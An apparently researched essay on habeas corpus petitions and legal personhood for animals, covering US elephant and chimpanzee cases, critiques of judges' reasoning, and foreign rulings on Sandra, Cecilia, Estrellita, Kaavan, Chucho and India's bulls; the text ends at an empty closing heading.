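In 2023 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a habeas petition for Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. A trial judge dismissed it that December. The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because the state's habeas statute covers only persons. The statute excludes animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be", according to Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025).

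The Michigan case concerned seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo, a private zoo in the Upper Peninsula. The NhRP didn't have reliable names for them all, so it called them Prisoners A to G. After the NhRP lost in the Court of Appeals, the state's Supreme Court declined to take the case in July 2026, as Pluta (2026) reported in *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*.

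The NhRP briefly appeared to do better in Pennsylvania. In *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*, Holt (2026) announced in January that Judge Mary McGinley had advanced a petition for elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. The NhRP counted this as the third habeas corpus order for an animal in US history, after one for Hercules and Leo and one for Happy.

McGinley issued two orders. The first set a hearing on the zoo's request to dismiss the case. The second required the zoo to justify the elephants' confinement on 2 March, but only if she refused that request. She granted it in February, so the zoo never had to justify the confinement. The Pittsburgh order therefore achieved less than either of the two earlier orders, which both led to hearings where the custodian had to defend the detention.

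The NhRP's bluntest defeat came on appeal. *Judgment Order* (Kunselman, 2026) described the case as one about "certain chattels that the Zoo owns, namely five elephants". Chattels are movable property. The three-judge panel took the case off its argument list and adopted McGinley's ruling as its own on 5 October. The decision is non-precedential, so it doesn't bind Pennsylvania judges in later cases.

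### Mari and Vaigai in Hawaii

Mari, 51, and Vaigai, 41, are Asian elephants captured in the wild. The Honolulu Zoo has had Mari since 1982 and Vaigai since 1992, and they share a 1.5-acre enclosure. The NhRP wants them in a sanctuary closer in size to the 6,400 acres they could roam in the wild, according to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026). The best-known American elephant sanctuary, in Tennessee, covers about 3,000 acres.

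The zoo's director, John Berry, has promised the elephants "exceptional care" and mentioned a project to refresh and expand their exhibit. The county then withdrew the remark about the exhibit, according to infonews.ca.

The NhRP filed a habeas petition for elephants in Hawaii in October 2023, and a circuit judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The state's Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in January 2026. In the main opinion, *Summary Disposition Order*, Hiraoka (2026) held that elephants aren't "persons" under Hawaii's habeas statute, that the statute has replaced the common-law writ, and that the common-law writ covered only persons anyway. The two other judges agreed with the result and suggested that the NhRP take its case to the legislature.

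The NhRP's one such success elsewhere came in 2023, when the city council of Ojai, California, passed an ordinance recognising elephants' right to bodily liberty, though no elephants lived there.

On 10 June 2026 the Hawaii Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, in a brief order by Devens, McKenna and colleagues (2026), *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*. The order is weak evidence of how the judges will rule, since New York's highest court also agreed to hear Happy's case and then ruled against her. Four justices and a circuit judge filling a vacancy heard the argument on 9 November in a school theatre, before about 500 students, as part of a court outreach programme.

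The Hawaiʻi State Judiciary's *Oral Arguments Schedule* (2026) lists two questions for the court: whether the habeas statute supersedes the common-law writ and, if not, whether that writ applies to animals such as Mari and Vaigai. The NhRP needs the court to answer no to the first and yes to the second. Its lawyer, Jake Davis, told the judges that leading elephant scientists had established the two elephants' autonomy. The city's lawyer, Patricia Sendao, said the NhRP was asking for "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare", according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026).

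Even a complete win in the Hawaii Supreme Court would not free Mari and Vaigai immediately. The case would return to the circuit court, where the city could still try to justify keeping the elephants. Civil Beat's *Should Animals Have Human Rights* (2026) reported that a decision would probably bind only in their case. An order to release them would apply only to them, but Hawaii's lower courts would have to follow the Supreme Court's interpretation of the writ in later cases. A dolphin at a Hawaiian resort, for example, would have a much better chance of a hearing.

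*The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (Ladao, 2026) reported that the case was still undecided in mid-November. No ruling had appeared by 6 December.

### What became of the animals

Hercules and Leo reached a sanctuary without a court order. Stony Brook stopped using them for research in 2015 and returned them to Louisiana. In 2016 New Iberia agreed to retire all of its roughly 220 chimpanzees to Project Chimps, a sanctuary in Georgia, and Hercules and Leo arrived there in March 2018.

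The lawsuit brought them publicity and may have helped, but changes in federal policy probably mattered more. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so laboratories needed a permit for harmful experiments. The National Institutes of Health decided the same year to retire its last research chimpanzees. Most of the chimpanzees that New Iberia agreed to retire had never been named in a habeas petition.

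By the time Tommy's second petition failed, his owner had sent him to the DeYoung Family Zoo, where he reportedly died in 2022. The NhRP brought its case for that zoo's chimpanzees after his death.

Two of the three Connecticut elephants died during the litigation, Karen in March 2019 and Beulah that September at a fair in Massachusetts. Happy stayed at the Bronx Zoo after losing her case. Kimba, one of the five Colorado elephants, also lost her case and later died after more than 40 years in captivity. Holt (2026), in *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant*, announced her death on 13 October, less than four weeks before the argument in Hawaii.

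## Are the courts' reasons for denying animals personhood sound?

Judges in different states have given much the same reasons for rejecting the habeas petitions. DiFiore (2022) gave nearly all of them in her majority opinion against Happy, the Bronx Zoo elephant, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*. Her colleagues Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera answered them in long dissents. Several of the reasons are poor, but that doesn't settle whether the animals should have won, since a court can reach a defensible result by a bad argument.

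### "Person" means a human being

DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". Rivera called this "question begging in its purest form", and she was right. The court had to decide whether the law should recognise an elephant's liberty, and it couldn't settle that by pointing out that the law had so far recognised only the liberty of humans.

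In Pennsylvania, Judge McGinley relied on dictionaries that define a person as a human being. She also cited a state act under which "person" includes companies, trusts and any "natural person". On appeal, Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, added, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ". That is historically false, because in 1860 New York's highest court upheld a habeas order freeing eight people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought from Virginia as her property.

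The argument from dictionaries is stronger in some states than in others. Colorado Lawyer reports that the Colorado ruling interpreted a statute, as McGinley's mainly did. The legislators who wrote "person" in those statutes surely weren't thinking of elephants. In New York, the majority and Wilson agreed that the statute governs only procedure and that judges decide how far the writ extends. Those judges can learn from a dictionary how people have used a word, but not whether to extend the writ.

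New York's highest court held in 1972, in a case about foetuses, that legal personhood is a policy matter and not "a question of biological or 'natural' correspondence". Wise, the NhRP's founder, criticised the 2014 ruling on the chimpanzee Tommy for ignoring that principle. But the decision also helps the other side, because the court left that policy choice to the legislature, and DiFiore cited it for that point.

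Companies are the obvious example of persons who aren't human. DiFiore replied that they are "legal constructs through which human beings act", that they bear duties, and that nobody can lock one up. Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University and the most persistent academic critic of personhood for animals, also sees little help for animals in the corporate example. In *How Might Corporations' and Nonhuman Animals' Personhood Compare*, Cupp (2024) thinks animals are unlikely to gain the constitutional right to equal protection that companies have. The distinction is fair, because the corporate example shows that "person" needn't mean "human" but isn't itself a reason to include elephants.

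Some judges would rather not decide whether an animal is a "person". Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, proposed asking directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty that habeas corpus protects. He allowed that a chimpanzee may not be a "person" but had "no doubt that it is not merely a thing". Wilson took the same approach with Happy, whom he described as an elephant, not a person.

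Visa Kurki's bundle theory gives this approach a theoretical basis. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the bundle includes protection of liberty, standing to sue and not being property, and that no single element is necessary or sufficient for personhood. A court could therefore protect Happy's liberty without declaring her a person or giving her anything else in the bundle. This would still be a large change, because the zoo would lose the power to decide where to keep its elephant, which is much of what ownership means.

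### No rights without duties

The argument from duties comes from Tommy's case. Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, held that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties, so it would be inappropriate to give them legal rights such as liberty. The underlying idea is a social contract, in which people accept obligations to society in return for its protection. DiFiore repeated the point and added that animals can't meet legal obligations "individually nor collectively".

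This argument rested partly on a misquotation. Peters quoted the jurist John Salmond's definition of a person as a being capable of "rights and duties", taking the quotation from Black's Law Dictionary. Salmond had written "rights or duties", as Liebman confirms from the original. The dictionary's editor agreed to correct the quotation after the NhRP pointed out the mistake. The American jurist John Chipman Gray, whose definition is equally standard, thought that someone with rights but no duties was still a person.

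Wilson's main reply to the argument was that the duty matching a right falls on other people, not on whoever holds the right. If a landowner has a right that strangers keep off the land, the strangers have a duty to keep off, and the landowner needn't owe them anything in return. Federal law likewise forbids people to capture bald eagles without a permit, and Wilson inferred that the eagles have a right not to be captured, even though they owe nobody anything.

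Whether the eagle itself holds a right is as disputable as whether a dog holds one under a cruelty statute. Wilson's general point is sound in either case, because the concept of a right does not require the holder to have duties.

American slavery is also a problem for the supposed bargain, because enslaved people had legal duties and hardly any rights in return. Liebman cites an 1859 case in which an enslaved woman named Amy was charged with stealing mail under a statute that applied to "any person". Chief Justice Roger Taney held that she was both property and a person under the statute.

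### Infants and severely disabled adults

The best-known objection to the duties argument is that some humans, such as newborn babies and adults in comas, can't bear duties either. Yet, as Fahey pointed out, nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's baby or for a parent with dementia. The capacity for duties therefore can't be necessary for using the writ. Fahey borrowed the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between moral agents, who can choose to act as morality requires, and moral patients, whom others can wrong. A baby is only a moral patient, and a chimpanzee could be one too.

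Peters conceded in a footnote that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but held that human beings collectively have that ability. In 2017 another New York appeal court wrote that infants and comatose people are still "members of the human community". On this view, personhood depends on belonging to a species whose members normally bear duties.

This answer largely gives up the original argument, since the baby now has rights because it is human, even though it can't bear duties. Fahey concluded that the 2017 ruling rested on "nothing more than the premise" that a chimpanzee isn't human. Wilson added that a social contract can't explain the result either, because contract theory doesn't let some members of a species bind the others without their consent. And if belonging to a group that contains duty-bearers is enough, the courts need to explain why that group should be the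 species and not all primates, which would include chimpanzees.

The species line has better defences than the ones the courts gave. Most babies will grow up to bear duties, and any adult may become disabled, so people have reasons to protect every human that don't apply to elephants. A rule that covers all humans also saves judges from testing anyone's abilities, which would be degrading and easy to abuse. These are good reasons to make every human a legal person, but they don't justify denying personhood to all animals.

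In 2018, seventeen philosophers, including Jeff Sebo, generalised this objection in a brief supporting Tommy and Kiko. They considered four possible grounds for personhood, which Sebo's *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* lists as species, contracts, community and capacities.

The philosophers rejected species membership because a biological category doesn't by itself explain why anyone deserves rights. They rejected the social contract because, in the classic theories, the people who make it already have rights, so it can't be what makes them persons. If personhood depends on belonging to a community, captive chimpanzees would qualify, since they already live among humans and depend on them. If it depends on capacities, any list modest enough to include all humans will also include chimpanzees. Impact Ethics' *Confronting a manifest injustice* (2018), a post by a co-author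 of the brief, gives the brief's conclusion that the courts had offered no adequate conception of personhood that covers all the humans it should and leaves chimpanzees out.

The argument about capacities is the hardest to answer, while the one about community seems weak, since a goldfish also depends on its owner. A defender of the courts could also say that personhood need not rest on a single ground. The law already accepts at least two, being human and being a company, and neither explains the other. The philosophers would then have to show why the law should add a third. But a court that makes this argument can no longer claim that the meaning of personhood excludes animals, only that nobody has yet chosen to include them.

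The co-author noted that Fahey had gone further than the brief. The philosophers worked within the law's two categories, persons and things, and argued that chimpanzees are persons. Fahey doubted that a judge has to choose between the two.

### Could personhood for clever animals harm disabled people?

Cupp's most serious objection starts from the same comparison. Cupp (2017), in *Cognitively Impaired Human, Intelligent Animals, and Legal Personhood*, accepts that some people with severe cognitive impairments may have less practical autonomy than an intelligent animal. The law still treats these people as full persons. Cupp fears that if courts began freeing chimpanzees for their intelligence, the public might come to see intelligence as the basis for rights, and people with less of it would look less deserving. Cupp doesn't accuse the NhRP of wanting this, and expects any harm to build over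 many years. Cupp (2016) would rather protect animals by demanding more responsible behaviour from humans.

DiFiore had a related worry that Wilson's approach led to a test of "functional intelligence". Wilson accepted that nobody may apply such a test to humans.

The NhRP replies that autonomy is sufficient for a right to liberty but not necessary. A chimpanzee would qualify by being autonomous, and a person with a profound disability would still qualify by being human. Fahey likewise affirmed that every human being has intrinsic dignity and value, whatever their abilities.

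This reply is logically sound, but Cupp is predicting people's attitudes, and people don't always distinguish sufficient conditions from necessary ones. Wilson's own dissent opens with a reason to take the danger seriously. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, an Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house, and The New York Times wrote that scientists did not rate his race "high in the human scale". Wilson told the story to show how badly accepted practice can go wrong, but it also shows that people have used rankings of minds to justify degrading other people.

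Wilson's explanation of disabled people's rights is not very reassuring either. He wrote that society grants them "simply because we, as a society, want to", whether out of sympathy, religious belief or fear of eugenics. If society's wishes are the only basis, a change in those wishes could threaten those rights. Cupp might also be concerned by Fahey's argument to Hawaii's Supreme Court in October 2026 that the writ should depend on a being's "intrinsic nature", particularly its autonomy.

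Still, the concern is speculative, since nobody has yet observed what happens to disabled people after an animal wins personhood. A court or legislature could also reduce the risk by stating in the same ruling or statute that every human is a person regardless of ability.

Another way to reduce the risk is to base animals' rights on sentience, as Gary Francione and Prall do. Prall argues for rights to bodily integrity and liberty, and probably to life, for all sentient animals. A sentience test eases Cupp's concern because it doesn't rank anyone by intelligence, and nearly all humans with severe cognitive disabilities plainly pass it. But pigs also pass it, and chickens almost certainly do, so a right to liberty would be very hard to limit to a few species. A narrower test based on autonomy would be easier to limit, but it raises Cupp's concern.

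### Where would it stop?

DiFiore asked about "cows or pigs or chickens", which people routinely confine far more tightly than the Bronx Zoo confined Happy. She predicted a great many petitions and "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", including risks to farming, medical research and pet ownership.

Wilson answered that courts decide habeas corpus petitions case by case. A judge would first consider the evidence about the animal, then the evidence about its confinement. A petition for an ant would fail at the first stage. One for elephants that live with others in the San Diego Zoo's 1,800-acre safari park might fail at the second. Courts often stop a principle short of its logical conclusion, for example by letting only close relatives recover for the distress of seeing someone killed. James Somerset's release in 1772 did not lead to mass releases either. England still had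 thousands of enslaved people, but only two gained their freedom in habeas proceedings the next year, both through settlements.

Both dissenters also tried to exclude domestic animals, arguing that people have bred them to live with humans. This is the weakest part of their opinions, and DiFiore was right to reject it. Breeding pigs to grow quickly doesn't make a sow suited to a crate in which she can't turn around. A petition for her would do quite well at both of Wilson's stages, since pigs are intelligent and social, and the crate is far smaller than Happy's enclosure.

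The sow's petition would probably fail at Wilson's last step, in which the judge weighs the animal's interest in release against the value of the confinement to the owner and to society. The Bronx Zoo had decided in 2006 to stop acquiring elephants, so Wilson thought the value of keeping Happy was low or nonexistent. A judge would be unlikely to say the same of the pork industry's confinement of sows. Wilson's approach therefore does have a stopping point, but it depends on how much people want to keep using the animal. The old test of unnecessary suffering in *Ford v. Wiley* had the same limitation.

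Sebo accepts the slippery slope and argues for following it all the way to insects, while conceding that this has few immediate practical implications. If Sebo is right, the lack of a stopping point shows only how many animals the law neglects. DiFiore was objecting to the problems that later cases would bring. Those problems can be a good reason for a court to be cautious, but they aren't evidence that Happy's own claim was bad, even if Sebo's conclusion is absurd.

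### A sanctuary is also confinement

New York judges normally grant habeas corpus only to someone entitled to immediate release. DiFiore wrote that Happy could get at most "a transfer between lawful confinements", and concluded from this that the writ doesn't suit animals.

Precedents contradict the argument that habeas corpus cannot be used to transfer a captive from one custodian to another. In 1986 New York's Court of Appeals held that a person could use habeas corpus to seek a move to an institution "separate and different in nature", though not a move within the same facility. Judge Fahey thought the lower court had misread that case when it ruled against the chimpanzees. English judges had used the writ to move children between custodians since at least 1724, when they sent ten-year-old Frances Howland to live with her uncle, although she was "very unwilling" to go. In 1774 Lord Mansfield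 placed six-year-old Anne Bissell in a school where both her parents could visit her.

DiFiore described the sanctuary as confinement "of slightly different form". Happy had about an acre at the zoo, and the Californian sanctuary that offered to take her has 2,300 acres, though no elephant can use all of it. Rivera added that Happy was unable to live free only because people had taken her from her herd as a calf. It seems unfair to hold the effects of her capture against her.

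The comparison with children does have a drawback for the NhRP. A judge who decides where a child should live considers which home would be better, and the zoo had evidence on that point. Its staff said that Happy became distressed during short moves within the zoo, and its chief veterinarian thought a transfer would seriously endanger her health. The sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants in captivity don't always get on. The NhRP disputed the zoo's conclusions with evidence of its own. A judge who weighed this evidence might have left Happy where she was, but would have had to hold a hearing first.

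### Leaving it to the legislature

DiFiore ended her opinion by writing that debate about animals "should be directed to the legislature", but she had earlier accepted that courts, not legislators, ultimately define the scope of the common-law writ. Rivera concluded that the judges were avoiding their own job: "The common law is our bailiwick." Wilson's best-known example of judges doing that job is the 1916 case *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, in which New York's highest court, without waiting for a statute, let an injured driver sue a car maker with whom he had no contract.

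Wilson also argued that judges had used habeas corpus to free people whom the law of the time allowed others to hold. His two leading cases support this less than he suggests. Mansfield found no law that authorised Somerset's detention, whereas New York's statute on elephants in entertainment exempts accredited zoos. In the Lemmon case, a New York statute had already freed enslaved people whose owners brought them into the state. The cases about wives are better evidence. Although the common law gave Catherine Marsden's husband authority over her, an English court freed her after he locked her in a hayloft.

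There is a good case for leaving a change as large as animal personhood to elected politicians. A legislature can hear from zoos, farmers and laboratories, choose which species to cover, phase in the rules and pay for sanctuaries, while a court hears two sides argue about a single animal. But animals cannot vote, so legislators have little incentive to act unless enough voters care.

Some legislatures have acted to rule out personhood for animals. In 2020 Florida barred local governments from granting legal rights to animals, plants or bodies of water, which would block an ordinance like the one Ojai passed for elephants. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further and banned personhood statewide for animals, artificial intelligence and the natural environment. In April 2026 Liebman treated Idaho's and Utah's laws as the only outright bans, though other states had considered similar bills.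 North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a ban on personhood that would have covered even corporations, but legislators turned it into a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

Idaho's law provides that animals "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's forbids any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising it. Liebman reads both laws as binding on courts as well as on agencies and lawmakers.

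It isn't clear how much the two bans prevent. They would rule out every legal right for animals under the orthodox theory of personhood, but under Kurki's theory a judge could in principle recognise a right for an animal and still obey the statute. In practice, a judge in Idaho or Utah would very probably reject an animal's habeas petition because of the ban.

Liebman thinks the way these laws passed is a reason for courts not to defer to legislatures. The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. The Utah sponsor, Walt Brooks, said his bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", although Utah still treats companies as persons. These arguments are poor, but voters can elect legislators who make poor arguments, and judges sometimes make them as well. DiFiore was deferring to New York's legislature, which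 has a better record, including its laws on elephant acts and on pets in divorces.

### Could the animals have lost for better reasons?

A court could drop the arguments from dictionaries, duties and transfer and still rule against Happy. It could say that it has the power to extend the writ beyond humans but shouldn't use it, because the effects would reach far beyond one elephant and legislators are better placed to control them. That is a respectable view of the judge's role, and it doesn't require claiming that elephants can't have rights. In Colorado and Pennsylvania, the wording of the habeas statutes also supports denying the writ.

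Courts could also have decided some of the cases on procedural grounds. Despite his criticism, Fahey would most likely have voted against Tommy and Kiko if the court had taken their appeal, because the NhRP had brought earlier petitions for both.

Rejecting the majority's reasons also doesn't mean that Happy should have gone to California. The two dissenters disagreed about whether she should. Rivera would have granted the writ and ordered the transfer because the zoo hadn't rebutted the evidence that elephants are autonomous. Wilson would have ordered only a hearing, with the outcome open.

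Wilson's position is better supported. The NhRP's experts had described elephants in general, and DiFiore noted that they hadn't commented on Happy's circumstances or care. The zoo's witnesses knew her but worked for the organisation that wanted to keep her. A trial judge could have heard from both sides and from an independent witness who had examined Happy.

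## What followed where courts outside the United States recognised animal rights?

The New York judges who ruled against Happy the elephant predicted that a win for her would destabilise society. Since 2014, courts in Argentina, India, Pakistan and Ecuador have ruled that animals have rights, and no such upheaval has followed. But the rulings had less effect than their wording suggests. Most concerned a single zoo animal or pet, and none gave farmed animals a right to leave the farm.

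*Animal Personhood* (2022), a survey of 27 cases from around the world, found only one successful habeas corpus petition, for a chimpanzee called Cecilia.

| Animal | Court | Main legal basis | What happened to the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra, orangutan | Two Buenos Aires courts, 2014 and 2015 | Animals as holders of rights | Moved to a Florida sanctuary in 2019 |
| Cecilia, chimpanzee | Mendoza trial court, Argentina, 2016 | Environmental rights and habeas corpus | Moved to a Brazilian sanctuary in 2017 |
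| Chucho, bear | Supreme Court of Colombia, 2017 | Habeas corpus | Stayed in the zoo after other judges annulled the ruling |
| Kaavan, elephant | Islamabad High Court, 2020 | Constitutional right to life | Moved to a Cambodian sanctuary in 2020 |
| Estrellita, monkey | Constitutional Court of Ecuador, 2022 | Rights of nature | Died before the case reached a hearing |
| Bulls used in sport | Supreme Court of India, 2014 | Cruelty statute, read with the constitution | Returned to the arena under state laws of 2017 |

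### Sandra and Cecilia in Argentina

In December 2014, a federal criminal appeal court in Argentina considered the case of Sandra, an orangutan who had lived in the Buenos Aires Zoo for about 20 years, and wrote that animals are subjects of rights. The court passed the case to the city's own courts without freeing her, although news agencies reported that she could go to a sanctuary. Mountain (2014), writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project, published a translation of the decision and acknowledged that its meaning was unclear. Verfassungsblog (2016) treats the court's remark about rights as a "somewhat obscure" aside.

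A second case used the *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights used in much of Latin America. In October 2015 Judge Elena Liberatori declared Sandra a non-human person, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015). Liberatori left it to experts to determine Sandra's needs, and their report would bind the city. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the city appealed and Sandra remained at the zoo for several more years. She reached Florida in November 2019, almost five years after the first ruling.

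Cecilia's case was quicker, largely because her custodian gave in. She had lived alone in a concrete cage at the Mendoza Zoo since January 2015, when the second of her two companions died. The animal rights lawyers who petitioned for her said the cage was above 40°C in summer and below freezing in winter. The province first replied that she was a thing and that nobody had detained her. It then offered to send her to another zoo, and finally agreed that a sanctuary in Brazil would be best.

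Judge María Alejandra Mauricio gave two separate justifications in *Presented by A.F.A.D.A about the Chimpanzee "Cecilia"* (2016), one of them environmental. Argentina's constitution gives everyone a right to a healthy environment and lets concerned associations sue to protect it. The courts read this right as covering natural and cultural heritage. Mauricio held that Cecilia was part of Mendoza's heritage, so the community had an interest in her welfare. On this reasoning, the right belongs to the people of Mendoza.

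The other justification was that great apes are legal persons themselves. Mauricio argued that a law against cruelty makes sense only if animals can feel it, and that a being that feels isn't a thing. She compared apes to young children, who have rights but need someone else to exercise them. Her reasoning skips steps, since Argentina's civil code classes animals as movable property and under Visa Kurki's theory a thing can hold a right. She also relied on a Universal Declaration of Animal Rights that she believed UNESCO and the United Nations had approved, although neither adopted it.

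Cecilia moved in 2017. Her case is a weak precedent for freeing an animal against its owner's will, because both sides had already agreed to the transfer. Mauricio also rejected the claim that the zoo had kept her illegally, since the 1897 law that created the zoo allowed caged animals.

The order covered Cecilia alone, but Mauricio asked the provincial legislature to help the zoo's elephants, lions, tigers and bears. Mendoza has since closed the zoo to turn it into an "ecopark" and sent several elephants to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia's case probably added to the pressure for these changes, though the zoo was in crisis before the ruling.

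### Estrellita and the rights of nature

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights. Article 71 entitles nature to respect for its existence and life cycles, and lets any person or community demand that public authorities enforce those rights. Courts had applied the article to rivers, mangroves and a forest. Montes Franceschini and Stilt (2023) point out in *Estrellita the Woolly Monkey and the Ecuadorian Constitutional Court* that the article had protected animals only as species.

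A woman identified in the judgment as Ana kept a woolly monkey named Estrellita at home for 18 years, from when the monkey was one month old. Keeping her was illegal. In September 2019 officials seized Estrellita and took her to a zoo, where she died 23 days later. Ana didn't know about the death when she petitioned for habeas corpus to get Estrellita back. After learning of it, she asked for the body.

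In *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), the Constitutional Court of Ecuador held by seven votes to two that animals are subjects of rights.

1. The rights of nature protect its parts as well as the whole, and an individual animal is one of those parts. It has value of its own, apart from its use to people or its role in an ecosystem.
2. What those rights require depends on the species. A condor needs carrion and a river dolphin needs fish, and only a migratory animal can have a right to its migration route.
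3. Wild animals have a right to behave freely. In general, people may not capture them, keep them, trade them or train them into human habits.
4. Rights have to fit the normal relations between species. A predator that kills its prey doesn't violate the prey's right to life, and humans are predators.

The court found that both sides had violated Estrellita's rights. It said she should never have been taken from the forest, but officials had also seized her without considering how 18 years in a house had affected her. A necropsy report attributed her death to long-standing illness, while Ana blamed the zoo, and the court found too little evidence to decide. It refused habeas corpus because Ana was by then asking only for Estrellita's body. In future cases, it said, judges should choose the best placement for the animal, regardless of what the petitioner wants.

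Judge Carmen Corral Ponce dissented. She objected, fairly, that Ana had used habeas corpus to continue an illegal captivity. She also objected to the name Estrellita, because the constitution gives only persons the right to a name.

The fourth step limits the ruling severely. The court used it to approve livestock farming, fishing and hunting, and accepted that people may domesticate animals for transport, clothing and recreation. The argument from predators is weak because most people, unlike jaguars, can live on plants, and the need to eat doesn't explain the use of animals for leather. The constitutional right to food and Article 74, which lets people benefit from natural resources, gave the court better legal support. The court also told judges to check that people don't treat animals bred for food or other uses abusively or disproportionately, an instruction that a lawyer could use to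 challenge battery cages.

To extend the ruling's benefit beyond the monkey in the case, which had died, the court gave the environment ministry 60 days to write rules for seizing and keeping wild animals. It also told the ombudsman to draft an animal rights bill within six months and the National Assembly to pass a law within two years of receiving it. The Assembly appears to have missed that deadline. Verfassungsblog's *Monkeys in Their Own Right* (2022) describes the judgment as the first in which the court explicitly extended the rights of nature to individual animals.

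### Kaavan and the Islamabad zoo

Sri Lanka gave the elephant Kaavan to Pakistan in 1985. He became aggressive after his only elephant companion died in 2012, so the zoo chained him. He swayed and pressed his head against a wall, according to the American Bar Association. The Islamabad Wildlife Management Board eventually took the city's municipal corporation to court over conditions at the zoo.

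In May 2020 Chief Justice Athar Minallah ruled that animals have legally enforceable rights and that the state has a constitutional duty to protect their welfare. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Kaavan Wins Freedom!* explains that he treated cruelty to animals as infringing the constitutional right to life. That right protects people, but Minallah reasoned that human life depends on the welfare of other species. He also drew on Islamic teaching, opening his judgment, *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Versus Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad*, with a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that condemns cruelty to animals.

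This ruling covered more animals than any of the Latin American rulings. Newsweek Pakistan reported that Minallah ordered the board to move every other animal out of the zoo within 60 days and barred it from taking new ones until an international agency had approved the site. He then supervised the work himself. In a later order quoted in the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *After Groundbreaking Animal Rights Ruling*, he noted the release of a marsh crocodile that had lived in a small cage.

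Kaavan flew to Cambodia in November 2020. Two of the other animals, a lion and a lioness, had died that July after handlers lit fires in their enclosure to drive them into crates.

Minallah wrote that every animal has a right to live in surroundings that meet its behavioural, social and physiological needs. A battery cage doesn't meet those needs for a hen, but his orders on captivity applied to the zoo and not to the country's poultry farms.

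### Chucho the bear wins and loses

Chucho, a spectacled bear born in captivity, had spent about 18 years in a forest reserve in the Colombian Andes. In June 2017 the authorities sent him to the Barranquilla Zoo, near sea level. A lawyer, Luis Domingo Gómez Maldonado, petitioned for habeas corpus. A court in Manizales refused it, but on 26 July a judge of the Supreme Court's civil chamber granted it and gave the authorities 30 days to arrange his return to semi-captivity, preferably in the reserve.

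The same court's labour chamber annulled the ruling three weeks later, on 16 August, after the foundation that runs the zoo complained that the ruling had violated its right to a fair procedure. The criminal chamber agreed in October. In *Judgement SU016/20* (2020), the Constitutional Court of Colombia upheld the annulment, by seven votes to two according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2021).

The majority held that habeas corpus protects people from unlawful detention, whereas Chucho's captivity was lawful and nobody proposed to set him free in the wild. It added that a Colombian judge has 36 hours to decide a habeas petition, far too short a time to compare two homes for an elderly bear. The facts were also disputed. Chucho had more than 2,500 square metres at the reserve and only about 200 at the zoo, but at the reserve he had been alone, with no medical records or feeding plan. The zoo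 gave him vets and a female companion.

This is a better reason than most of those the New York courts gave. But the Colombian judges also admitted that their law had no procedure for questioning the welfare of an animal in lawful captivity. They suggested using an existing action that protects collective interests such as the environment. Judge Diana Fajardo's dissent, summarised in the court's *Report No. 03* (2020), answered that the captivity of one bear may not affect the environment enough for that action to work. Mauricio had faced the same gap in Mendoza and reached the opposite conclusion, that habeas corpus had to be used because no other procedure was suitable.

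The precedent didn't help the next bear either, a cub called Remedios. A judge in Medellín refused the cub habeas corpus in August 2019 (LP Derecho, 2019).

### India's bulls

In jallikattu, a sport from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, men try to hang on to the hump of a running bull. In May 2014, in *Animal Welfare Board of India v. A. Nagaraja*, two judges of India's Supreme Court banned jallikattu and bullock-cart racing, finding that both broke the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act of 1960. They read the Act in light of the constitution, including the right to life and the citizen's duty of compassion for living creatures, and wrote of animals' own right to dignity. The campaign group PUCL, in *Jallikattu violates the dignity and civil liberties of non-human animals*, credits the judgment with inspiring the ruling on Kaavan.

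Mass protests broke out in Tamil Nadu in January 2017, and the state amended the Act to exempt jallikattu from its main cruelty provisions. According to JURIST's *Jallikattu* (2023), the declared aims were to preserve the state's culture and native bull breeds. Karnataka and Maharashtra passed similar laws for buffalo and bullock-cart races.

On 18 May 2023 five Supreme Court judges unanimously upheld all three laws. They noted that the constitution gives animals no fundamental rights, as The Leaflet reported, and held that the court couldn't protect animals from every kind of pain. They also accepted that the new rules had made the sports less cruel.

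The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The 2014 ban rested on a statute, which the states then amended. Only a constitutional right could have overridden the amendments, and although the 2014 judges wrote as if bulls had one, their decision did not depend on it. Bharti, in *Jallikattu Tug of War, and Indian Supreme Court's Tango*, considers the first judgment superior and the second a "Giant Leap in Reverse". The second judgment was a defeat for the bulls, but it reversed less established law than the wording of the first suggests.

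### Why these courts could act

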